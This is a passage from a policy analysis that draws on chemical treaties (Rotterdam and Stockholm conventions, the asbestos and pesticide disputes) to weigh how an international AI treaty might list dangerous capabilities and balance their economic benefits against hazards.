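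It could also offer the producer an exemption limited to poorer countries without an affordable substitute. A company mainly worried about schools in Malawi should be willing to accept this, provided the exemption covers the cost of serving them. If the company insists on keeping the capability off the schedule everywhere, it is more likely to be concerned about its sales in richer countries.

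## Can claims of benefit be used to block a listing?

Economic objections can block a listing even when a treaty's listing criteria exclude economic value. For two decades, members of the Rotterdam Convention have failed to list chrysotile, or white asbestos, a fibrous mineral that manufacturers mix with cement to make roofing sheets and water pipes. WHO says chrysotile causes asbestosis, mesothelioma and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.

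### Chrysotile asbestos

Before the treaty's conference in October 2006, a review committee of 31 experts had found that chrysotile met the criteria. Most participants supported the listing, but it needed consensus and seven states objected. According to Renner (2007), in *Policy*, the objecting states cited either chrysotile's usefulness or scientific uncertainty about its health effects. Every other type of asbestos was already listed, but those types no longer had much of a market.

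Canada was one of the seven, and its government funded the Chrysotile Institute. The institute's president told Renner that other forms of asbestos and careless past practices had caused most of the disease, and that chrysotile cement made affordable water pipes for poor countries.

The number of objectors has varied since then. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* named seven in 2013, and Larson's *Russia helps block export restriction on asbestos* (2015) named four. The longest list comes from a group that supports the industry, the International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile". Its *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019) credited ten states with keeping chrysotile off the treaty's list that year. Kazan-Allen's *UN Convention Defiled*, written for a campaign against asbestos, named six in 2023. The *Daily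 report for 7 May 2025* by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, names the 2025 objectors.

| Meeting | States that objected | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine | Renner |
| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe | The Irish Times |
| 2015 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe | Larson |
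| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe | Chemistry World |
| 2019 | Cuba, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe | International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile" |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe | Kazan-Allen |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia | Earth Negotiations Bulletin |

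At the 2025 meeting, Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. India, Laos, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan said chrysotile was important to their economies. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. A Kazakh employers' group spoke about jobs in the cement industry. More than 30 countries and the EU supported the listing, but the conference could only defer the item to its next meeting.

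The industry behind this dispute is fairly small. Renner cites a 2005 estimate that trade in chrysotile was worth $600 million a year. World consumption of asbestos has fallen by nearly 55% since 2000, according to Flanagan's *Asbestos* (2026), written for the US Geological Survey. Mines produced about 960,000 tonnes in 2025, including 310,000 in Russia, 250,000 each in China and Kazakhstan, and 150,000 in Brazil. Russian asbestos sold for $480 to $500 a tonne between 2022 and 2025, according to *A Peek behind Russia’s Asbestos Curtain* (2026), from IBAS, the campaign that Kazan-Allen writes for. At that price, world output would be worth less than $500 million a year.

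### Did economics decide the outcome?

Four of the six objectors in 2025 openly gave economic reasons, although the treaty's criteria don't include such reasons. Russia and Kazakhstan spoke only about the science, and nobody can prove a government's motives from its speeches. But the conference has accepted since 2006 that chrysotile meets the criteria, so the two countries were disputing a settled point. Some of the six objectors, however, joined the treaty after 2006.

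States have also changed their positions in ways that fit an economic explanation. Canada objected to listing in 2006, when it still had asbestos mines, but spoke in favour of it in 2023, after its mines had closed. India mines little asbestos but used 482,000 tonnes in 2023, more than any other country in IBAS's *Global Asbestos Snapshot August 2025* (2025).

This pattern has exceptions. Brazil still mines chrysotile but supported the listing in 2025. Its supreme court has ruled the mining unconstitutional, Flanagan reports, so the government had less reason to defend it. Iran objected in 2006 and 2019 but has since supported the listing.

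So economic interest is probably the main reason for the deadlock, although cost was never a criterion. The delay helps the sellers. Solidar Suisse, a Swiss aid organisation, and some unions suggested at the 2025 meeting that the asbestos lobby uses the failure to list chrysotile to argue that people can use it safely.

### Attempts to get round the consensus rule

In 2023 Switzerland and other states proposed a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference had failed to list. Members that ratified the change could add chemicals to the new list by a three-quarters vote if consensus failed, and exporters would need the importing country's explicit consent to ship them. Opponents said two lists would be confusing, and China argued that the plan amounted to changing the existing list, which members can do only by consensus.

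After days of argument, Nigeria asked for a vote. Russia twice challenged the president's decision to hold one, and lost both challenges in secret ballots. The proposal then won 92 of 132 votes, short of the 99 it needed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023).

Kazan-Allen complains that many delegates had left by then. But 141 members had voted on Russia's challenges, and even if the nine of them that didn't vote on the proposal had all supported it, it would have had 101 of 141 votes, or 72%. India pointed out that the 40 states voting against it represented more than half the world's population.

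Far more states voted to keep the consensus rule than have ever objected to listing chrysotile. One reason may be that different states want to protect different chemicals, so a government frustrated by the rule in one case may need it in another. Argentina and Paraguay, for example, supported listing chrysotile in 2025 but opposed listing the weedkiller paraquat.

Members also have not settled the conference's general voting rules. In 2023 the EU asked for the option of deciding by a three-quarters vote, while China, Saudi Arabia, Argentina and Brazil defended consensus. The conference postponed a decision that year and again in 2025.

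### Paraquat and the farmers who use it

Paraquat is highly poisonous, and many countries ban it. The conference agreed years ago that strong liquid forms of it met the criteria, but has discussed them at seven meetings without listing them. In 2025 Guatemala, Argentina, Paraguay, Ecuador, Guyana and Venezuela objected to listing them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

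The Rotterdam Convention's (2025) draft report of that meeting records their reasons without naming the speakers. They said farmers had no affordable alternative against resistant weeds, and that a listing would threaten food supplies and small farmers' livelihoods. One acknowledged that a listing isn't a ban but called it an indirect barrier to trade. Another delegate said his country's farmers also used paraquat, and that he didn't object to listing it.

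That remark suggests the objectors were worried about what buyers and regulators would do after a listing. Their worry has some basis. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and a separate international framework has a target of ending the use of such pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina says that private certification schemes treat a listing as a ban, making it harder for its farmers to sell crops. Observers replied that certifiers had acted against many of the pesticides before any listing.

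A study on the convention's website found no conclusive evidence that listing certain pesticides affects their price or international trade in them. That is weaker than evidence of no effect. Delegates still cited the study in the debates on two other pesticides, but the objectors weren't persuaded. One observer told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that states claim trade losses "which they can't systematically prove".

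Companies also argue their case directly. In 2025, CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers, told members discussing the fungicide iprodione that it was safe and had no affordable alternative (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Iprodione also went onto the agenda of the next meeting.

### The Stockholm Convention's record

Under the Stockholm Convention, costs are considered openly, after experts have found a danger, and members have listed far more of what the experts recommended. By September 2024 they had listed all 22 pollutants the experts had recommended. In 2025 they added three more entries: the pesticide chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals.

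Economic claims still influenced those decisions, mostly through exemptions. Members may keep using chlorpyrifos against specified crop pests, locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks and termites. For medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which make plastics flexible, the exemptions cover uses from medical cables to ammunition paint, and some could last until 2041. The committee had judged many of these exemptions unnecessary. One delegate complained that states had "bypassed rigorous review" by raising them at the conference. The EU asked members to stop doing this, although one observer recalled that the EU had itself requested exemptions for defence uses.

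The record of 22 out of 22 may also leave out resistance at an earlier stage. The committee reviewed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a related group, for ten years before recommending them for listing, partly because industry used them so widely. A state that can delay the experts' review has less need to block their recommendation.

### UV-328 and the aircraft

UV-328 protects plastics from sunlight. Members listed it for elimination in 2023, with exemptions for replacement parts in older vehicles, machines and medical devices. During the review, the airline industry had assured the committee that it was already switching to alternatives in sealing tape and adhesives. This assurance turned out to be wrong, as UV-328 was in nearly 4,000 planes on their way to customers in more than 60 countries.

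Each plane contained only 8 or 9 grams of the listed substance, about 35 kilograms in total. But accepting delivery of one could put a country in breach of the treaty, and several members had opted out of the whole listing to avoid this. Ethiopia asked for a new exemption, and in 2025 the conference reopened a listing for the first time.

In Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, Giulia Carlini, an environmental lawyer, said the proposal called the treaty's credibility into question. Delegates feared that companies would ignore the expert review and ask for exemptions later. They limited the new exemption to certain aircraft uses, set it to expire by the end of 2030, and asked any state that used it to report every year. They also urged one another not to amend a listing this way again.

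The industry mistakenly understated its need for the chemical. A committee that looks for exaggerated benefits can therefore miss benefits that nobody has reported. An AI committee could easily miss such benefits too, because a hospital, for example, may not know which model its software supplier uses.

### Why have the two treaties fared so differently?

This comparison doesn't establish that weighing costs openly prevents blocking, because the two treaties differ in several other ways. Under the Stockholm Convention, members can outvote an objector, as they did in 2015 when India opposed listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and lost by 94 votes to two. Such votes are rare, but a state that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain for an exemption instead of trying to block the listing.

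The kind of chemical matters too. Most of the Stockholm Convention's first 12 pollutants were already falling out of use when members agreed to eliminate them. Chrysotile still had a large market and, as a mineral, could never have been listed under that treaty.

Chlorpyrifos is a better comparison because both conferences considered it in the same fortnight, and most states belong to both treaties. Members of the Stockholm Convention agreed on 4 May 2025 to eliminate chlorpyrifos. Four days later, members of the Rotterdam Convention gave up on an agreement that would only have required them to share information and ask for consent before trading it. Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* (2025) had described this contrast while the talks were still going on.

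Economic losses alone don't explain why countries agreed to the ban but not the warning, since the ban should have caused larger losses. The ban included exemptions for the farmers who needed the chemical, while the Rotterdam Convention had no similar provision, and Russia's opposition was enough to stop the listing there. Some delegates also thought the Rotterdam Convention should not list chemicals that other treaties already control, so the ban may have weakened the case for the warning.

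The voting rule and the exemptions probably explain more of the difference than the cost assessments do. But members use the assessments when deciding which exemptions to grant, so the effects of the assessments and the exemptions are hard to separate.

### Would an AI listing be easier to block?

Opponents of listing chrysotile could not withhold the evidence, because doctors in many countries had studied sick workers and any laboratory could examine the fibres. But a few AI developers hold most of the records of how people use their models, how the models behave in internal tests, and which attacks the developers have stopped. A government could choose not to require its companies to share these records, then object that the evidence for a listing is insufficient.

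Most of those developers are in the United States or China. Both countries gain tax revenue, jobs and military strength from them, and far more money is at stake than with asbestos. Under a consensus rule, either country could block any listing alone.

China and the United States have both defended such a rule before. In 2023 China argued against holding the vote on Annex VIII. The United States isn't a member of the Rotterdam Convention, but its representative also spoke against the change and warned of "a troubling precedent", according to Kazan-Allen.

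States that use AI but don't produce it could join the producers in opposing a listing because they fear losing a service. An exemption might satisfy these states, but it would do little for a producer that wanted to sell everywhere.

### Economic claims in AI lobbying

Companies already use economic arguments against national and regional AI rules. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that differing state laws could slow American companies in their competition with China, and asked for federal relief from those laws. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness.

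Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in the same month. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on them.

American campaigners have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It campaigned into 2026 against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's law on advanced AI. The fund's leaders said state laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership.

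The claims may still be true. Overlapping rules cost money, and Airbus mainly buys AI rather than selling it. But lost future sales are hard to verify, and the data on AI's benefits are so weak that each side can choose a favourable figure. These campaigns concerned laws that a single legislature could pass or amend. In a treaty that works by consensus, a company would need to persuade only one government to block a listing.

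### When hazard claims serve a company

Companies can exaggerate danger as well. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this pattern in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day.

A listing could help established AI companies in the same way. If it required a licence costing $5 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of that revenue on the licence, while a company with $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the listing even if the capability were fairly harmless.

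OpenAI's March 2025 submission made both kinds of argument. It asked for relief from state laws, and it also described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and proposed restricting Chinese models because of privacy and security risks. Those risks may be real, but OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulation that would favour the company. Anthropic's leaders rejected the charge.

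Several developers then asked for a slower pace. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed that pacing was needed. The news agency ANI reported that Elon Musk, whose company also trains models, endorsed Amodei's position.

These statements could be sincere or selfish. A slower pace would reduce the leading companies' sales and restrict them more than companies that are years behind. But if everyone slows down together, the leaders stay in front. A committee can't settle the question by studying motives, and it doesn't need to. If a company says that a rival's model can break into hospital computer systems, independent testers can check, and they should run the same test on the company's own model.

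### Which safeguards would work?

Drafters could put the burden of proof on whoever claims a benefit. This works when a state asks for something members can refuse, such as an exemption, but not when a state can block a listing just by withholding its consent. For example, the states that objected to listing paraquat never had to prove that their farmers lacked alternatives.

Open data would help outsiders test such claims. The committee could publish each submission with its funding and calculations, and reject any figure whose source its staff hadn't seen. Some material would have to stay confidential, such as customers' records or details of unrepaired flaws. But openness has limits, since publishing the study of pesticide prices didn't sway the governments that had already made up their minds.

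Independent reviewers need access to the models, and drafters could make that access a condition of membership. If a developer refused to give the treaty's testers access, the committee could presume that its model had the capability in question. A state could then no longer cite a gap in the evidence that it had created itself. Members could also refuse to consider any exemption that the committee hadn't examined, which would have stopped many of the late requests at the Stockholm conference. They would still need a way to correct honest mistakes like the one over UV-328, preferably small exemptions that expire automatically.

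Deadlines can help either side, depending on what happens when time runs out. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed that the Rotterdam conference drop any item it hadn't resolved after three ordinary meetings. Chrysotile would have dropped off the agenda, so countries opposed to listing it would only have had to wait. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal. An AI treaty could do the reverse and bring a recommended listing into force after, say, six months unless a majority voted against it. Governments would probably accept this more readily for notification duties than for a ban.

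Majority voting is the strongest protection against a few objectors. If the states that spoke in 2025 had been the only ones to vote on listing chrysotile, the listing would easily have won three-quarters of the votes. But drafters must include majority voting from the start, because states that benefit from a veto seldom give it up, as the vote on Annex VIII showed. Under majority voting, though, states without AI companies could outvote the few that have them, and a treaty that lists capabilities over American and Chinese objections may soon have neither country as a member. Drafters could require a majority of the main producers as well as of all members, but two producers could then block a listing together.

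Opt-outs make majority voting easier to accept, but attackers anywhere can use an AI model hosted in a state that has opted out. States can also opt out of much more than they object to, as when they rejected the entire UV-328 listing because of a few grams of the chemical in each aircraft. An AI treaty could let an outvoted state refuse a licence scheme or a ban while still requiring it to report serious incidents and admit testers. The committee would then keep receiving evidence from the states most likely to dispute its findings.

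## At which stage should benefits be weighed?

Two treaties could use the same experts and the same test results and still treat the flaw-finding capability differently, if they weighed its benefits at different stages. In an invented case, attackers who use the capability cause $12 billion of damage a year, and defenders gain $20 billion a year from it. Members could choose among three control measures:

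| Measure (invented figures) | Damage prevented per year | Benefit lost per year | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | $1 billion | $0.02 billion | $0.98 billion gained |
| Licences | $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion gained |
| Ban | $9 billion | $20 billion | $11 billion lost |

Licences do the most good here. But if attackers caused ten times as much damage, and each measure prevented ten times as much, a ban would be best. Its net gain would be $70 billion, compared with $58 billion for licences. To compare speed, suppose also that testing for danger takes three months, assessing the benefits takes nine, and the conference of the parties needs one more month to vote.

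### One capability, five procedures

If the treaty ignores benefits at every stage, a technical body tests AI models and studies records of attacks, and after four months the conference chooses the ban because it prevents the most damage. The ban costs $11 billion a year more than it saves. The drafters could avoid this by making notification the only duty that a listing brings, but notification would be too weak if attacks became ten times as costly.

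If benefits are part of the listing criterion, a committee of experts compares $12 billion of damage with $20 billion of benefits and leaves the capability off the schedule. The committee can study both sides at once, so it finishes in ten months. But members get no controls, not even notification, and they miss the $4 billion that licences would have gained them. The committee could find that licences are worthwhile by comparing measures instead of totals, but it would then already be choosing a control measure.

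A two-step design gives members the best result but takes the longest. The technical body publishes its finding of danger after three months. Economists and security specialists then use evidence from developers and defenders to work out what would be lost under each measure, and the conference chooses licences in the thirteenth month.

A treaty that considers benefits only when granting exemptions would ban the capability after four months and then take, say, six more to process applications. Suppose the exempted defenders keep $15 billion of the benefit, but some of their copies leak, so the ban prevents $7 billion of damage instead of $9 billion. Members would then gain $2 billion a year. The exemptions committee relies on what applicants tell it, and a company may not know that it needs an exemption, as the makers of aircraft parts found with UV-328. A small hospital whose supplier never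 applied would lose its protection.

Members could also leave benefits to the final vote. The experts would report only on danger, and each government would weigh its own gains and losses without having to explain them. The decision could take four months, or it might never come. Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 ended without a decision. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that more than 120 countries took part and nearly 100 pushed for binding rules. The United States, Israel and Russia, all arms producers, objected. Because the talks required everyone's agreement, the countries gave themselves two more years to draw up proposals, which may not be binding. The case shows that a veto can stall a decision, but it shows less clearly why states use one, because both trade and military advantage were at stake.

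The results in this table come from reasoning about invented figures, not from observing any treaty.

| Where benefits count | Who weighs them | Time to a decision | Result for flaw-finding | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nobody | 4 months | Ban, $11 billion lost | Members give up more than they save |
| Listing criterion | Expert committee | 10 months | No listing, nothing gained | One doubtful total decides everything |
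| Control measure, after a hazard finding | Assessors, then the conference | Finding after 3 months, control after 13 | Licences, $4 billion gained | Delay, and pressure on the finding |
| Exemptions | Exemptions committee | Ban after 4 months, exemptions after 10 | Ban with exemptions, $2 billion gained | Some defenders never apply, and exempted copies leak |
| Final vote | Each government | 4 months, or never | Whatever survives the vote | Governments give no reasons, and a few may hold a veto |

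The two-step design does well here partly because the example supplies accurate figures, which a real committee would not have. But it also gives better results than a benefit criterion when the figures are wrong. If the assessors thought licences would cost $8 billion a year instead of $2 billion, they would reject licences and recommend notification, which would still gain members nearly $1 billion. Under a benefit criterion, a similar mistake would leave members with no gain.

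### The two-step design

A published finding of danger is useful even when governments can't agree on what to do about it. A hospital can buy better defences, an insurer can ask which customers are exposed, and any state can pass its own law without repeating the tests. The next conference can also build on the finding instead of starting over. Chrysotile asbestos still isn't on the Rotterdam Convention's list, but anyone who wants to restrict it can point to the experts' recommendation to list it.

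Some American policy proposals also assess hazard first. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies set a common scale of AI hazard levels within six months, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would have its own safeguards. A model's usefulness would therefore not affect which safeguards applied to it, unless officials had considered costs when they assigned safeguards to levels. A treaty that weighed benefits in a separate second step could respond to each capability individually, but it would involve more work and more lobbying.

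The second step also needs measures that inspectors can check. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right, members have workable options between notification and a ban, but otherwise the assessors could spend nine months costing a licence scheme that nobody can enforce.

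In the two-step design, the finding of danger may prejudice the later choice of controls. Once a UN-style body has called a capability a global danger, a delegate who proposes requiring only notification may look reckless. Some of this influence is proper, since a greater danger justifies stricter control, but it becomes a bias when the word "dangerous" affects delegates more than the evidence does. The technical body could limit this bias by reporting what a model did, in how many attempts and against which defences, and the assessors could always include "no control" among the options they cost.

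The consequences of a finding can also influence the finding itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have more reason to produce low risk estimates when a high one has consequences. Even honest treaty experts might be influenced in the same way. Suppose that missing a real danger would cost $80 billion, and that a committee of experts wants to minimise expected losses. If a finding of danger leads to licences, a false alarm costs $2 billion, and the committee should report a danger whenever its probability exceeds 2 ÷ (2 + 80), or about 2.4%. If the finding leads to a ban, a false alarm costs $20 billion and the threshold rises to 20%. A committee that put the probability at 10% would therefore report a danger if the result were licences but not if it were a ban, even with the same evidence.

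So a two-step design works as intended only if the finding doesn't trigger a ban and the experts believe that it won't. It would also help if they reported a probability, as Richard Jeffrey wanted scientists to do, though they might still be tempted to skew the number.

Delay is probably the most serious problem. The Stockholm Convention's committee meets about once a year and normally completes one stage at each meeting. The European Union proposed the pesticide chlorpyrifos in 2021, and members listed it in 2025. Finke assumes, from recent trends, that American developers are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that assumption, even the 13 months in the invented case would end well after a second country had the capability.

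Some of the delay is avoidable. Assessors could begin costing the measures when a state nominates the capability, and withhold their figures from the technical body until it has published its finding. That would cut the 13 months to 10. They could also cost a standard licence scheme in advance, since inspectors' salaries and reporting systems would cost much the same for any capability. A finding could bring a notification requirement into force at once, while members consider stricter measures.

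None of this would help much if AI began to improve AI faster than committees can meet. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, identifies automated AI research as the capability most likely to "outrun any fixed standards review cycle". The paper proposes requiring developers to report on this automation every quarter and to disclose any material change within four business days. A treaty body that received these reports would at least know when its timetable had become too slow.

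### A ceiling that benefits can't lift

A treaty can let benefits count only up to a set level of danger, much as Meta's 2025 framework did. Members consider the costs of control measures when choosing one for a capability below that level, but they prohibit any capability above it, however valuable.

Koessler and colleagues gave an early account of how limits like this could work for AI. They define a risk threshold as the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given size. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public from one plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require operators to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". This usually means adding each safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the gain in safety.

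In the invented case, replacing licences with a ban would cost another $18 billion a year and prevent another $3 billion of damage. Members would stop at licences unless they took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than six times the gain. This rule favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, which would reject any measure that cost more than it saved. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that critics call the rule vague and say it holds back innovation.

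Drafts of AI treaties have used the same structure with computing power in place of risk. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ operations and a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴. Developers of systems between the two must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and assessments of the probability of harm. States prohibit systems above the upper threshold.

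Another draft, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, bans training runs above the same upper limit but allows exceptions. Its Executive Council could, by a two-thirds majority, let a project such as medical technology exceed the limit under supervision if the director-general considers it safe. The exception corrects for the use of computing power as a proxy for danger, rather than treating benefits as a reason to accept danger. A large model that only reads X-rays may exceed the limit without being able to hurt many people. Drafters who set the limit by capability would have much less reason to allow exceptions, since a model that can shut down a country's hospitals can do so regardless of who trained it or why.

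Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable. They advised working backwards from a tolerable risk to a capability that testers can measure. For flaw-finding, members might agree on the highest yearly chance they would accept of an attack that closes most of a country's hospitals. Analysts would then trace the steps to such an attack and estimate how capable a model would have to be to push the risk above that limit. The schedule would name that level of capability, perhaps breaking into a well-defended test network in half of all attempts.

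Economic benefits still matter when members decide how high to set the ceiling. Koessler and colleagues list three questions members would have to answer: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about the harms and benefits. Once set, the ceiling would prevent members from reopening those questions for a particular model. But it might not hold, because a government that had agreed to it in principle could change its mind when one of its own companies reached it.

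### Where would the ceiling lie?

Drafters couldn't copy the nuclear figures unchanged. An annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 may be tolerable as an upper limit for the neighbours of one power station, but an AI model can affect everybody. In a country of five million people, that risk would mean 500 expected deaths a year. Even the "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million would mean five. Regulators in other industries often require an accident that could kill a thousand people to be much less likely than one that could kill ten. A treaty could likewise set several probability limits, with the lowest for irreversible or cross-border harms.

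Governments have endorsed the idea of a ceiling more readily than any specific number. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. According to Jackson and colleagues, 27 countries and the EU backed a parallel ministerial statement. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues found that most threshold definitions were still qualitative. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which describes the help a model gives someone making a biological weapon, cover the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that would be.

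They describe a more exact method, which some of them developed for cyberattacks. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each event has a probability that depends on the events before it. Analysts could use one to estimate the chance that a threat crosses the ceiling, taking better defences into account, and link that estimate to an audit or a pause. But the number of probabilities can grow exponentially as analysts add causes, and experts have little past data on which to base them. The basic version also can't represent a loop, such as attackers changing their methods after defenders respond. For now, a ceiling that depended on this calculation alone would lead to constant disputes about the inputs.

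American law has also moved towards thresholds, mainly through state laws. Tam notes in *United States* that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Proposals in Congress would let officials suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that would set mandatory safety thresholds and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He rejected a full pause, partly because of AI's "great benefits". His position resembles the mixed design, in which benefits are a reason to continue AI development in general but not to approve a particular model. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders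 want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. They would write that limit into the statute, so that only another law could change it.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a movable limit in OpenAI's proposal of the same day. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. Tying the limits to safeguards makes sense because the same capability is less dangerous when developers can monitor it reliably. It also gives developers a strong interest in how the safeguards are measured.

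### Who should set it?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, since companies would otherwise choose how much danger to impose on everyone else. No world regulator exists, so a treaty has to assign that decision to someone.

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, are one candidate. Under the conditional AI safety treaty, they would judge when a pause was necessary, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*. The paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), covers risks including cyberattacks and malfunctions. Institutes can act faster than a conference, but their testing experience only equips them to measure a risk. Whether people should accept that risk is a political question.

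The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives governments more power through its Executive Council's veto. Training runs in the monitored range also need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Because the two countries are rivals and each has a veto, neither is likely to approve the other's runs carelessly. But they also have the most to gain from a high limit, and a smaller state that bore the harm would have no vote on it.

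Governments would also disagree about which dangers should have a ceiling. Goldberg observes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that perceptions of AI's risks differ greatly among governments, particularly between developed and developing countries. One state may worry most about loss of control, and another about attacks on a hospital network run by two technicians.

The conference should probably choose the harms and the tolerated chances, and the technical body should translate them into tests. It should also be easier for the conference to lower the ceiling than to raise it, for instance by requiring a simple majority to lower it and three-quarters to raise it, because a mistaken restriction is easier to reverse than a mistaken release. The technical body would need permission to update its tests without a vote so that they keep pace with new models.

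### Listing before the evaluation is finished

Provisional listing would let members act on early evidence and complete the assessments afterwards. Drug control already allows this in some cases. Under the 1961 narcotics treaty, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can order provisional controls on a substance while it waits for the WHO's assessment. American law lets the government place a new drug in the strictest national schedule for two years, extendable by one, after considering only evidence of abuse and danger to health. Approved medicines are exempt, so even this fast procedure takes some account of usefulness.

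The US government has also restricted AI models at short notice. In June 2026 it effectively stopped the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, a campaigning essay in Persuasion, reports that officials used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, and that the company had to disable them altogether. A government can therefore act within weeks, or faster. But this restriction was indiscriminate, and defenders who relied on the models presumably lost access too.

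*Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, suggests a gentler approach. Decisions to block or release a model would have a time limit and be reversible where possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get the model first. On the invented figures, 90 days of licences would cost about $0.5 billion and prevent about $1.5 billion of damage, while a 90-day ban would cost about $4.9 billion and prevent $2.2 billion. A provisional listing that let trusted defenders keep their access would thus avoid most of the cost of acting early. It should always forbid releasing the weights, because members couldn't undo a release later.

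Developers may tolerate short delays. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a powerful new model to build its successor. It also reports that he wrote that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. But Anthropic chose its own delay, and a company might react differently to a delay requested by a rival's government.

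A provisional listing also needs a rule for what happens when its term ends. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, a monitored training run is approved if the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days. But the agency can extend its review as often as it likes, subject to appeal, and an order to pause a run lasts until the agency thinks it safe to continue. A developer would have a reason to withhold data until the deadline if a provisional listing lapsed automatically, while a state that wants to hamper a competitor would have a reason to prolong the review if the listing continued automatically. Members could make the listing lapse after a year, not counting any time when the developer owed the testers information.

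### Taking a capability off the schedule

Members would need a way to remove a capability from the list once defenders had caught up with it. Removal can take decades. The 1961 narcotics treaty placed cannabis in its schedule for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. Members took it out of that schedule only in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, after WHO recommended the change, and they left it under the treaty's ordinary controls.

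Finke studied how an agreement to limit AI might loosen its restrictions. He surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Writing such criteria for AI would be hard because people would try to defeat them. He expects companies to push for looser limits, and others might try to keep the limits in place after AI had become safe.

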